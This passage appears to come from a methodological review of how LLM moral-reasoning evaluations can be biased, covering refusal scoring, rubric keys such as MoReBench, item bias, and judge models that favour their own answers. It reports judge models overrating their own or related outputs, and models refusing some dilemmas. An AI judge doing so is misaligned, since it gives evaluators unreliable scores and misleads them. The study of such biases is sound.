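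*ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models apply values in different settings, ran the same kind of analysis with scenario templates instead of writers. Removing any one of ten templates hardly changed the ranking of models by how often they used the correct ethical framework (rank correlations were at least 0.98). For a ranking by appropriateness, where the models' scores were close together, the correlation fell as low as 0.78.

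Using several models as writers from the start reduces each one's influence. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), several models wrote items and separate judge models filtered them for quality. Huang and colleagues had models from five developers revise their instructions. All five models were also targets, so each received its own wording once and competitors' wording four times. The other five targets never received their own wording, so the method balances the advantage only among the first five.

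Yuan and colleagues also had models paraphrase each other's questions. Each model then revised its own answer key after seeing the other models' answers, and the researchers gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined results. This raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The weighting is harder to justify for moral questions, because a set of scenarios with unusual results may cover a real disagreement that the others miss.

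### Familiar dilemmas

Human-written test items avoid the advantage that a model has on items it wrote itself, but models may have seen the human-written items in training. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively worse on nearly all the model-written tests. They traced this to those models' exposure to the human-written tests, which had inflated their scores there.

A model that has seen a moral dilemma in training may repeat a published answer to it. Suppose model A approves of diverting the runaway trolley 90% of the time and model B 75%, but both approve 70% of the time in a new dilemma with the same moral structure. The 15-point gap on the trolley problem is then weak evidence of how the models judge unfamiliar cases.

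Researchers have tried two ways to limit models' prior exposure to test items. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with known training data. This protection is temporary, since later models may have trained on the posts. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the questionnaire items and two researchers edit the results, so that the exact sentences would be new. The models' answers were acceptably consistent across the original and reworded versions, which is evidence against memorized wording as the main influence. However, a model could still recognize a famous problem, such as the trolley dilemma, after rewording.

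### Reasoning, hidden instructions and updates

Even with fair items, two models may be tested under different conditions. In the study of yes-or-no bias, Huang recorded both the reasoning setting requested and the reasoning that took place. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of calls and GPT-5.6-Luna did none on 60.5%. Comparing the two at "low effort" would largely mean comparing a model that answers immediately with one that often reasons first. A large token budget didn't guarantee reasoning either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven tokens from a budget of 8,000.

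Software can also add text that the evaluator doesn't see. Huang tested Gemini 3 Flash first through a client program and then by direct request. The model's stance on a dilemma differed by an average of 0.335 on a scale from −1 to 1, which Huang attributed to context that the client had added. OpenAI's Codex client also sent about 1,072 tokens describing its tools, and Anthropic's client added 115 tokens.

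The main results used direct requests, but only the two Gemini models also received a one-line instruction to answer directly and follow the format. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had the unusual view of the Rwanda dilemma that looked like a genuine moral difference. The instruction alone doesn't explain that view, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the same line and had a stance of −0.73, close to the other developers' models. Running a few Claude and GPT models with the line would show how much it matters.

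Developers can change a model without changing its name. Between Huang's earlier and later runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas about a veterinarian, and a measure of its preference for the first option moved by 0.09 over seven weeks. An evaluator who tests one model in June and another in August can mistake such changes for differences between the models.

A model's answers can change between runs even when the model hasn't been updated. When Huang sent identical prompts again days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Luna 85.6%. But Luna's average stance moved by less than 0.001, so most of its changes were probably random. Evaluators can limit the effect of model updates by testing all the models over the same days and repeating a fixed set of questions at the start and end.

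### Answers that a program can't read

A program that extracts answers can fail more often for one model than another. Huang asked models to answer some questions with "+" or "−". Claude Haiku 4.5 usually put a formatting character before the symbol, so a strict program could read only 12.0% of its answers, compared with 97.5% for a program that ignored the formatting.

Such failures can also depend on the answer. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 often put its "yes" or "no" in bold with a full stop, and the strict program rejected 2,400 of its 6,912 answers, though all but one of those were readable. The program succeeded more often on dilemmas where the model had a strong stance, with a correlation of 0.50. Dropping the failures therefore removes a disproportionate share of close cases and makes the model look more decided than it is. Huang's conclusions about the direction of the model's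 biases held when a more tolerant program read the answers.

Evaluators should report the failure rate for each model and read a sample of the failures. If they loosen the rules for one model, they should apply the new rules to every model.

### Refusals

A refusal is harder to correct for, because there may be no answer to recover. Sonnet 4.5 refused all of the more than 6,000 requests about two veterinary dilemmas, while Luna answered all of them. Huang's main results leave out both dilemmas.

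Suppose models A and B hold the same stance on each of 100 dilemmas about breaking a rule to prevent harm. Both would approve of breaking the rule in 60 of the 80 easier dilemmas and in 4 of the 20 hardest. A answers all 100, but B declines to answer the 20 hardest.

| Treatment of refusals | A | B | Apparent gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as disapproval | 64% | 60% | −4 points |
| Score them halfway | 64% | 70% | +6 points |
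| Drop them | 64% | 75% | +11 points |
| Use only dilemmas both answered | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Report bounds | 64% | 60–80% | −4 to +16 points |

Counting a refusal as wrong makes sense in a maths test, but in a test of moral stance it assigns the model a view that it didn't express. Dropping refusals can create a false gap between models. If model A answers every dilemma and model B refuses the hardest ones, A's answers to all the dilemmas are compared with B's answers to the easier ones. Comparing the models only on dilemmas that both answered removes this gap, but it leaves out the hardest dilemmas, where they might really disagree. With many models, the shared set can also become very small.

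The bounds come from assuming first that B would have disapproved in every missing case, then that it would have approved in every one. This method requires no guess about the missing answers, but the bounds are often wide. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used matching and worst-case bounds to examine whether models express different views to users who describe themselves as liberal or conservative. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimated difference could lie anywhere from −0.045 to 1.146, so the missing answers could in principle reverse its direction.

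*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used Lee bounds, which are usually narrower. This method trims the group that answers more often until both groups have the same response rate, once by removing its highest scores and once by removing its lowest. It assumes that whatever makes one group refuse more often never makes anyone answer who would otherwise have refused. That may be unreasonable for two models that decline different topics.

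Excluding models that refuse often is simpler, but refusal rates depend heavily on the test conditions, so an evaluator might exclude a model under one set of conditions and keep it under another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) dropped four models from one Swiss political questionnaire because they refused more than 25% of the questions. In its test on Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. In Huang's study, Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 rating requests about the veterinary dilemmas with reasoning off, and none with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens.

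The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Huang's program flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but 118 of them discussed the dilemma and declined to put a number on it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, and the researchers excluded these because they needed a strict ranking. But "it depends" can be a considered moral view, so the evaluator should report how often each model gives that answer.

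### Developers that test their own models

A company that evaluates its own model makes all these choices itself and can favour the model without intending to. The translation study by Xu and colleagues is a useful case because four of its five authors work at Google and Gemini was one of the three models tested. Xu and colleagues gave all three models the same prompts and had each company's model write and judge a complete test. The table shows the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is best.

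| Model that wrote and judged the test | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have accurately reported a win by publishing only the row from its own model. Readers of a developer's moral evaluation should therefore check who wrote the prompts and whether a judge from another company ranked the models in the same order.

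The scoring of refusals can also affect how models compare. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that developers score answers presenting both sides at the midpoint of the political scale, whereas its own main analysis treats refusals as missing. Suppose a model scores 2 whenever it takes a position, on a scale with a midpoint of 5, but declines to take one 80% of the time. Midpoint scoring gives it an average of 4.4, which looks close to neutral. That average fairly describes what most users would read, but it hides the model's leaning when it does take a side.

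## Rubrics and answer keys

Chiu et al. recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the rubrics for MoReBench, which scores open-ended moral analyses. The rubrics serve as the answer key, and an answer key can bias scores toward one model, just as a question can.

### From a moral analysis to a score

Each MoReBench scenario has 20 to 49 criteria. An expert writes them, gives each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and sorts them into five groups: identifying the relevant considerations, clear reasoning, logical reasoning, a helpful outcome and a harmless outcome. A second expert edits the rubric. The target model then analyses the scenario, and a judge model, GPT-oss-120b, marks each criterion as met or not met.

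An answer earns points by meeting positive criteria and by avoiding negative ones:

score = 100 × (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

A model's final score is its average over all scenarios.

In one scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas has a last chance to collect medical data, but a climber named Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. Suppose a model recommends turning back because of the risk to Alex and doesn't discuss what the research might achieve. The table shows how this answer scores on five of the rubric's 20 criteria.

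| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the conflict between research and safety | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains that turning back could cost a treatment for hypoxia | +3 | No | 0 |
| Identifies Alex as the strongest climber | +2 | No | 0 |
| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with a colleague | −3 | No | 3 |

The answer earns 9 of 14 points, or 64%. One more sentence about hypoxia would raise the score to 86%. The third criterion is odd because the scenario describes Alex as the most reliable climber, not the strongest. A judge could therefore mark down an answer that repeats the scenario's description.

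On the full rubric, an empty answer would score 12, since it avoids both negative criteria. This hardly affects comparisons because nearly every model gets those points.

Length is more of a problem, because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. Chiu et al. therefore also report a corrected score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. In the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest model scored highest before the correction and the largest scored highest after it. The correction is severe, since it halves the score of an answer that is twice as long even if all the extra text is relevant.

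### Checking the judge against experts

Chiu et al. tested the judge on 100 scenarios, with answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Two experts independently decided whether each answer met each criterion. Their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For each of 7,176 answer-criterion pairs, the researchers then picked one expert's label at random and treated it as correct.

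The researchers measured each candidate judge's accuracy with macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" decisions equally. They calculated it separately for each of the three models and for two types of scenario, and reported the lowest of the five values because a judge with a good average could still perform poorly on one model. GPT-5 scored 77.5 and GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3. They chose GPT-oss-120b because it cost $1.91 to run instead of $156.12.

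If the two experts said "yes" equally often, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 88 for one expert checked against the other. The judge scored 76.3, so it was noticeably less reliable than a second expert, though the comparison is a little unfair because 76.3 is the worst of five values.

Similar accuracy on every model also doesn't rule out differential bias, because the errors can go in opposite directions. Suppose the answers of models A and B each meet 60 of 100 criteria, and the judge makes 20 mistakes on each model. For A, 15 of the mistakes are wrong "yes" decisions and 5 are wrong "no" decisions, while for B the counts are reversed. A scores 70 and B scores 50, yet the judge's macro-F1 is 78 for A and 80 for B. An evaluator should therefore count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" decisions separately for each target model.

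### Do the rubrics favour one conclusion?

Chiu et al. intended the rubrics to assess reasoning, whichever course of action a model recommends. To test this, they randomly assigned a conclusion in each of 30 cases and had one group of experts write a high-quality argument for it. A second group argued for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not significant (t-test, p = 0.56).

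This result is weaker than it looks, because the random assignment would cancel out most of the bias the test was meant to find. Suppose every rubric favours one conclusion by 20 points. Each group would have the favoured conclusion in about half the cases, so their averages would still be close. A better test would compare the two arguments case by case, or label the conclusions consistently, such as "breaks the rule" and "keeps the rule". If most rubrics favoured keeping the rule, models that tend to keep rules would score higher than other models even if their reasoning were no better.

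Some rubrics may favour a conclusion by design. The instructions allowed criteria for a helpful outcome to specify a definite answer, especially in scenarios where an AI system has to act. The second expert was told to check that such rubrics also covered the opposing considerations.

### Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis

Chiu et al. found that models fell well short of the rubrics, particularly in logical reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that much of the shortfall comes from the task and the answer key.

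They first asked models to write a rubric for each case, as the experts had done. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric. On 100 cases, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6–89.0% of the human considerations, weighted by importance. The same models' open-ended answers scored only 68.2–71.9 against the human rubrics.

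Next, they examined the wording of the criteria. In one case, a student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. An answer meets the human-written criterion if it "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. To meet GPT-5.4's criterion, it only has to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits the dog. The judge decided that the same answer failed the human criterion but met GPT-5.4's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the matching model-written ones.

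This gap ranged from 0.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, so demanding wording may bias some models' scores more than others'. Each model's answers also seem to have been graded on criteria from a rubric that the same model wrote. If so, part of the gap could come from the advantage models have on tests they write.

Finally, Zhu and Lazar applied the rule in MoReBench's instructions that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria in the 500 public cases and proposed a new version of each one it flagged as breaking the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each proposal. Together, the two models changed 44% of the criteria. For example, one criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The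 new version requires the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, such as the effect on treatment options.

### Level and comparison

The new criteria raised the mean score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Original key | Rewritten key | Gain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 | 16.8 | 1st → 1st |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 | 17.1 | 4th → 8th |
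| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 | 17.3 | 6th → 10th |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 | 19.6 | 9th → 5th |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 | 19.3 | 10th → 9th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 | 20.8 | 13th → 13th |

Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, so most of the change is a common bias. This bias matters a great deal for judging whether models are good at moral reasoning in absolute terms, which Zhu and Lazar dispute, but much less for judging which model is better. The top three and bottom three models kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two keys is 0.85.

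The models that changed rank were mostly in the middle, where the scores are very close. Under the rewritten key, only 1.4 points separate the models in 4th and 11th place. An evaluator who reported that GPT-5.4 had overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro would be relying on a lead of 1 point.

The choice of text to score may matter more than the wording of the key. Chiu et al. focused on thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Open models provide the full traces, while closed models usually provide summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces met 32% of the criteria for identifying considerations, the lowest of the 14 models tested. Zhu and Lazar scored open-ended answers from a different but overlapping group of models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first.

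### How much a ceiling explains

The range of scores narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6. This could mean the original key exaggerated the differences between models, but scores also bunch together as they approach 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 24.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 could gain up to 36.6.

On average, the rewriting removed 63% of the gap between a model's score and 100. If it had removed exactly that share for every model, the range would have shrunk to 4.3 points. It shrank less than that, so the ceiling can explain all of the narrowing. Sonnet 4 fell further behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in relative terms, losing 1.5 times as many points under the original key and 1.9 times as many under the new one.

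A large ceiling effect makes a key less useful for comparing models, whether or not the key is fair, because criteria that every model meets can't separate them. The two small models in the study, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B, both met 3,780 of the 4,581 positive criteria that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote. Statistical methods can help by accounting for each item's difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this for ordinary benchmarks and suggests that it could delay the point at which strong models become indistinguishable. But such methods still need some criteria that strong models fail.

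### Fairer or merely easier?

Zhu and Lazar scored five models separately on the rewritten and unchanged criteria, which gives some idea of whether the rewriting went too far. The three strong models' average rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and stayed at about 87 on the unchanged criteria, which had already passed the generality check.

The rewritten criteria ended up much easier than the ones that passed, but they should have been about as hard if narrow wording had been the only problem. Stopping at 87 would have kept about three-quarters of the gain, so roughly a quarter looks like overcorrection. This estimate is rough because the two sets of criteria may cover matters of unequal difficulty.

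The expert-written arguments in Chiu et al. could provide a more direct test. The experts wrote high-quality, medium-quality and deliberately poor arguments. The poor ones imitated a middle-school pupil who decides quickly and ignores important considerations. If the poor arguments also scored around 90 under the rewritten key, the key would be too easy. If only the high-quality ones did, Zhu and Lazar's case would be much stronger.

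A second concern is that GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and was also one of the models scored. It rose four places and gained 19.6 points, compared with the 18.8 it would have gained by closing the average share of its distance to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the final decisions on the rewrites, gained slightly less than expected by this measure and fell four places. These figures are consistent with a small advantage for GPT-5.4, but an advantage of under a point can't explain the 18-point rise in the mean.

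Zhu and Lazar defend their choice of GPT-5.4 by comparing it with two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. All three judged that human criteria broke the generality rule more often than criteria from any of 14 language models, but they disagreed about which human criteria broke it. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 failed 47.9% of the human criteria, while only 23.8% were failed by all three judges. A stricter reanalysis could rewrite only the criteria that all three failed. Because the judges are all language models, they may share a preference for the way language models write, so philosophers should check a sample of the decisions.

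An evaluator could test for such a preference by having GPT-5.4 reword criteria that already passed, without making them broader. If scores rose anyway, some of the original gain probably came from the style of the new wording.

### Writing a rubric and analysing a case

Zhu and Lazar's rubric-writing results also have more than one possible interpretation. Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) captured 81.2–86.2% of the human considerations. The frontier models led them by only 3 points in rubric writing, compared with about 15 points on average in open-ended answers.

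Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what the experts considered important. The matching may also have been lenient, because the judge compared each human criterion with a model's whole list, which gave longer lists more chances to match. In a similar sample of cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with 23 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. To measure how often matches occur by chance, an evaluator could compare human criteria with a model's rubric for a different dilemma.

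The matching method similarly affects coverage, meaning how much of what matters a rubric includes. Zhu and Lazar found 2.26 times as many points unique to the models' rubrics as points unique to the experts'. Most of the excess was advice on how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The totals for consequences, duties, rights and roles were close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts. Zhu and Lazar accept that critics may not count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration. They chose cases where the experts' rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, which should have favoured the experts.

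Even a complete list of considerations would not show that a model can weigh them. A person can list everything relevant to the Himalayan expedition and still give bad advice about whether to turn back. Zhu and Lazar agree that the tasks are different and that rubrics can't fully test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. They reply that an open-ended answer can be good without mentioning everything, so a missing consideration is not evidence that the model failed to recognize it. Evaluators who want to compare advice should therefore score the advice and use rubric writing as a separate test of what a model knows.

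### Single points, several routes and independent authors

Criteria that combine several requirements can distort comparisons between models as well as lower scores. Suppose model A covers a given point 80% of the time and model B 60%. If a criterion requires two independent points, A meets it 64% of the time and B 36%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 28. Splitting the criterion in two restores the original gap. MoReBench's instructions required this, but the German shepherd criterion shows that some compound criteria passed the review.

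A fair answer key also needs to allow full marks for more than one course of action. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides four possible courses of action for each of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, with about 13 scoring points for each course. Judge models match a free-text answer to one or more courses and count how many of the relevant points it covers. One course in each dilemma has a weight of 1.5 because annotators considered it closest to universal values, but the weight cancels when an answer matches only one course. A model can therefore get full marks for a well-argued answer that the annotators would not have chosen.

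Four courses of action can still be too few. When Hao and colleagues examined 100 answers that matched none of the four, 62 suggested something else, such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. The other 38 were too vague to match. A model that often suggests other options could lose marks for it, so evaluators should report each model's share of unmatched answers and add a course of action when many unmatched answers make the same reasonable suggestion.

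In MoReBench, a second expert edited the first expert's rubric. This can catch mistakes but leaves the first expert's approach largely in place. If two experts wrote rubrics separately, an evaluator could score every model on both and see whether the ranking changed. Because MoReBench had 53 experts, an evaluator could also leave out one expert's rubrics at a time, as with scenarios from different writers.

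### Criteria that are harder for one model

A criterion can be clear, general and still harder for one developer's models than for equally capable models from another. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. In the simplest statistical model of a test, the Rasch model, the probability of meeting a criterion is

σ(θ + β)

where θ is the target model's overall performance and β is how easy the criterion is. If the criterion functions differently for one group, that group needs an extra term, δ:

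σ(θ + β + δ)

If θ + β = 0 and δ = −1, models in the affected group meet the criterion 27% of the time, compared with 50% for equally capable models outside it.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They sorted models into three bands by overall refusal ability, then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each band, one request at a time. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference.

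Stewart and colleagues found a handful of requests that models of similar overall ability from the two developers handled differently. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on ability with the same type of request, such as direct requests or requests for copyrighted text. Two models with the same total score can be good at different types of request, and matching on the total then makes individual items look biased. Stewart and colleagues caution that the developers may still differ in particular areas.

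The groups were also small. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of school tests, excluded questions with fewer than 100 pupils in either group. Few developers have released that many models. A rubric criterion usually applies to only one scenario, so one answer from each model gives very little information about it. To get more information, evaluators can group similar criteria across scenarios or collect repeated answers.

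Chiu et al.'s results for thinking traces show what to look for. The last row combines the groups, weighting each by its share of all criteria.

| Criteria met | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying considerations | 52.8% | 48.9% |
| Clear reasoning | 48.4% | 52.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Helpful outcome | 32.3% | 49.1% |
| Harmless outcome | 82.5% | 81.3% |
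| All criteria (approximate) | 49% | 51% |

The totals are nearly equal, but Claude Opus 4.1 met far fewer of the criteria for a helpful outcome. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the same pattern in other benchmarks, where models with similar overall results do well on different groups of questions.

Such a gap may be a real difference between the models or a fault in the evaluation. Chiu et al. inspected Claude's traces and found that the traces often analysed the considerations in a detached way and proposed a compromise without concrete steps. That would be a weakness in an adviser, but Claude may have left its recommendation for the final answer, which the trace score does not cover. An evaluator can check this by scoring the final answers on the same criteria. If the gap disappears, the original result depended on where Claude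 put its recommendation.

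## Judge models that favour their own or related answers

MoReBench's judge model, GPT-oss-120b, also scored answers from its own model family. If it scored them more generously than other models' answers, the GPT-oss models gained an advantage that rewriting the rubric would not remove. This would be family preference, a judge's tendency to overrate answers from models of the same developer or lineage. Family preference and self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, are both differential biases.

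Researchers have mostly measured these biases on maths, code, summaries, medical advice and general requests. Their methods are easier to apply to moral answers than their numerical results are.

### Choosing one's own answer

A judge that usually picks its own answers may have written better ones. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two reasoning models compare their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. QwQ-32B chose its own answers 93.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models chose them 92.4% of the time. DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose its own 53.8% of the time, while the panel chose them 49.0% of the time. QwQ chose its own answers far more often, but exceeded the panel's rate by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the other model. A high rate of choosing a related model's answers is just as ambiguous, because that model may be better.

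In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported an early finding of self-preference. They found that models could recognize their own news summaries and that better recognition went with stronger self-preference. They measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own summaries and for other models' summaries. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues object that this gap includes any real difference in quality.

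*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reran the summary experiments with a control for poor judging, and the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than inferior summaries by other models. The reversal is not conclusive either, because each result rests on only 59 to 173 summaries and GPT-5, from the same developer, decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favoured GPT summaries, the ones it still marked as inferior would have been unusually poor, which could explain why the judges chose them less often.

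### Two judges that each prefer themselves

Suppose models A and B each answer a moral dilemma, and each then scores both answers. Judge A scores A's answer 2 points higher than B's, and judge B scores B's answer 0.5 points higher than A's. Let d be the true difference in quality, positive if A's answer is better, and let sA and sB be the bonuses that the judges give themselves:

d + sA = 2

−d + sB = 0.5

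Adding the equations gives sA + sB = 2.5, so the two judges' self-preference totals 2.5 points. But there are three unknowns and only two equations. If neither bonus is negative, d could lie anywhere from −0.5, where judge A has all the bias, to 2, where judge B has all of it. Averaging the judges gives A a lead of 0.75 points, which is correct only if the bonuses are equal. (General strictness again cancels in the gap.)

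A neutral third judge, C, supplies the missing equation. If C scores A's answer 1 point higher than B's, then d is 1, and the bonuses are 1 for judge A and 1.5 for judge B. If C isn't neutral, its bias is added directly to the estimate of d.

| C's lean | True difference (d) | Judge A's bonus | Judge B's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 points towards A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
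| 0.8 points towards B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The scores from A, B and C are the same in all three rows, so they can't show which row is true. A fourth judge from another developer would help. If its scores differed from C's by more than chance would explain, at least one of the two must be biased, although agreement might only mean that they shared a bias.

The limits on d also fail if a judge undervalues its own answers. With a bonus of −0.5 for judge B, d would be −1.

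### Difference from a reference score

Chen and colleagues put this idea into practice with three models as the neutral judge: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The majority choice of the three serves as the reference. The researchers subtract the reference's rate of choosing a judge's answers from the judge's own rate. In their model, the expected result is the average over all questions of

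σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where δ is the quality gap between the two answers, b is the judge's bonus for its own answer, and σ is the logistic function.

The method assumes that the reference models are unbiased, or that their biases cancel out. To check the reference, Chen and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People preferred the large model's answer in 63% of pairs and the reference favoured it in 66%, but people and the reference agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. The similar totals suggest that the reference has little overall bias between these two models, but they don't rule out a bias towards some other model.

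The measure also depends on how close the answers are in quality. A bonus of 0.5 raises the judge's rate of choosing itself by 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but by less than 2 points when the judge's answers are much better (δ = 3). Evaluators who compare self-preference across judges should therefore pair each judge with models of similar quality.

A third weakness is more serious, because a judge with no preference can get a high score by judging badly. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, exceeded the reference by 41.7 points. It could have got that result by choosing winners at random if its answers deserved to win about 8% of the time.

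### Poor judging that looks like self-preference

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this, which they call an evaluator-quality baseline. They first select the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, and measure how likely the judge is to choose its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's, and measure again:

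self-preference = P(choosing its own inferior answer) − P(choosing another model's inferior answer)

A judge that guesses will choose each of the two inferior answers about equally often, so the effects of its guessing cancel out. The table gives four results from 16 models and nine datasets.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
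| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Qwen2.5 0.5B does seem to have been choosing at random. Only 51% of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined stayed statistically significant, and they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertain judging. That average combines very different cases. On maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5 72B still had an excess of 20.0 points, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell to −5.1.

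The correction reduced measured self-preference by about 89% on maths and coding but by 68% on questions about truthfulness, where answers are harder to check. Only three judges took the truthfulness test. Moral answers may be closer to those on truthfulness.

The baseline assumes that the replacement answer is about as bad as the judge's own. Both lose to the same rival, but one may lose narrowly and the other badly. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' overall success rates correlated at 0.85 with those of their replacements. Their results also held when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Most moral dilemmas have no wrong answer to match, so an evaluator would have to match answers on detailed reference scores. The replacement should also come from another family, because otherwise the subtraction removes family preference along with poor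 judging.

A judge that passes this test can still make real differences between models look smaller. If it guesses on hard questions, it gives weak models too many wins and strong models too few.

### Answers of equal quality

An evaluator can also restrict the test to answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 20 other models on a 10-point scale. They treated two answers to a question as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

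A judge that often changes its verdict when the order changes will rarely choose any answer twice. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer twice − rate of choosing a designated other answer twice

For LongCat-Flash-Chat, this difference is 74.1% − 43.4%, or about 31 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is 19.3% − 42.2%, or about −23 points, so Claude usually favoured the other model's answer. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge favours its own answers.

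The scores are too imprecise for the threshold used to define equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 that separates "equal" from "unequal" pairs. When three experts grouped answers by quality in deliberately difficult cases, their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Some of LongCat's 31 points could therefore come from answers that were slightly better than the ones classified as their equals.

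The baseline does not fully remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one, so on average it equals half the judge's rate of consistent choices. It therefore corrects for indecision but not for a preference for certain kinds of answer. A judge that rewards long answers from any model will appear to favour itself if it also writes long answers. This preference does benefit the judge's own model, but hiding which model wrote each answer would not remove the advantage, whereas equalizing length might.

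### Separating self-preference from family preference

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate the two biases together with a regression on human scores. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + noise

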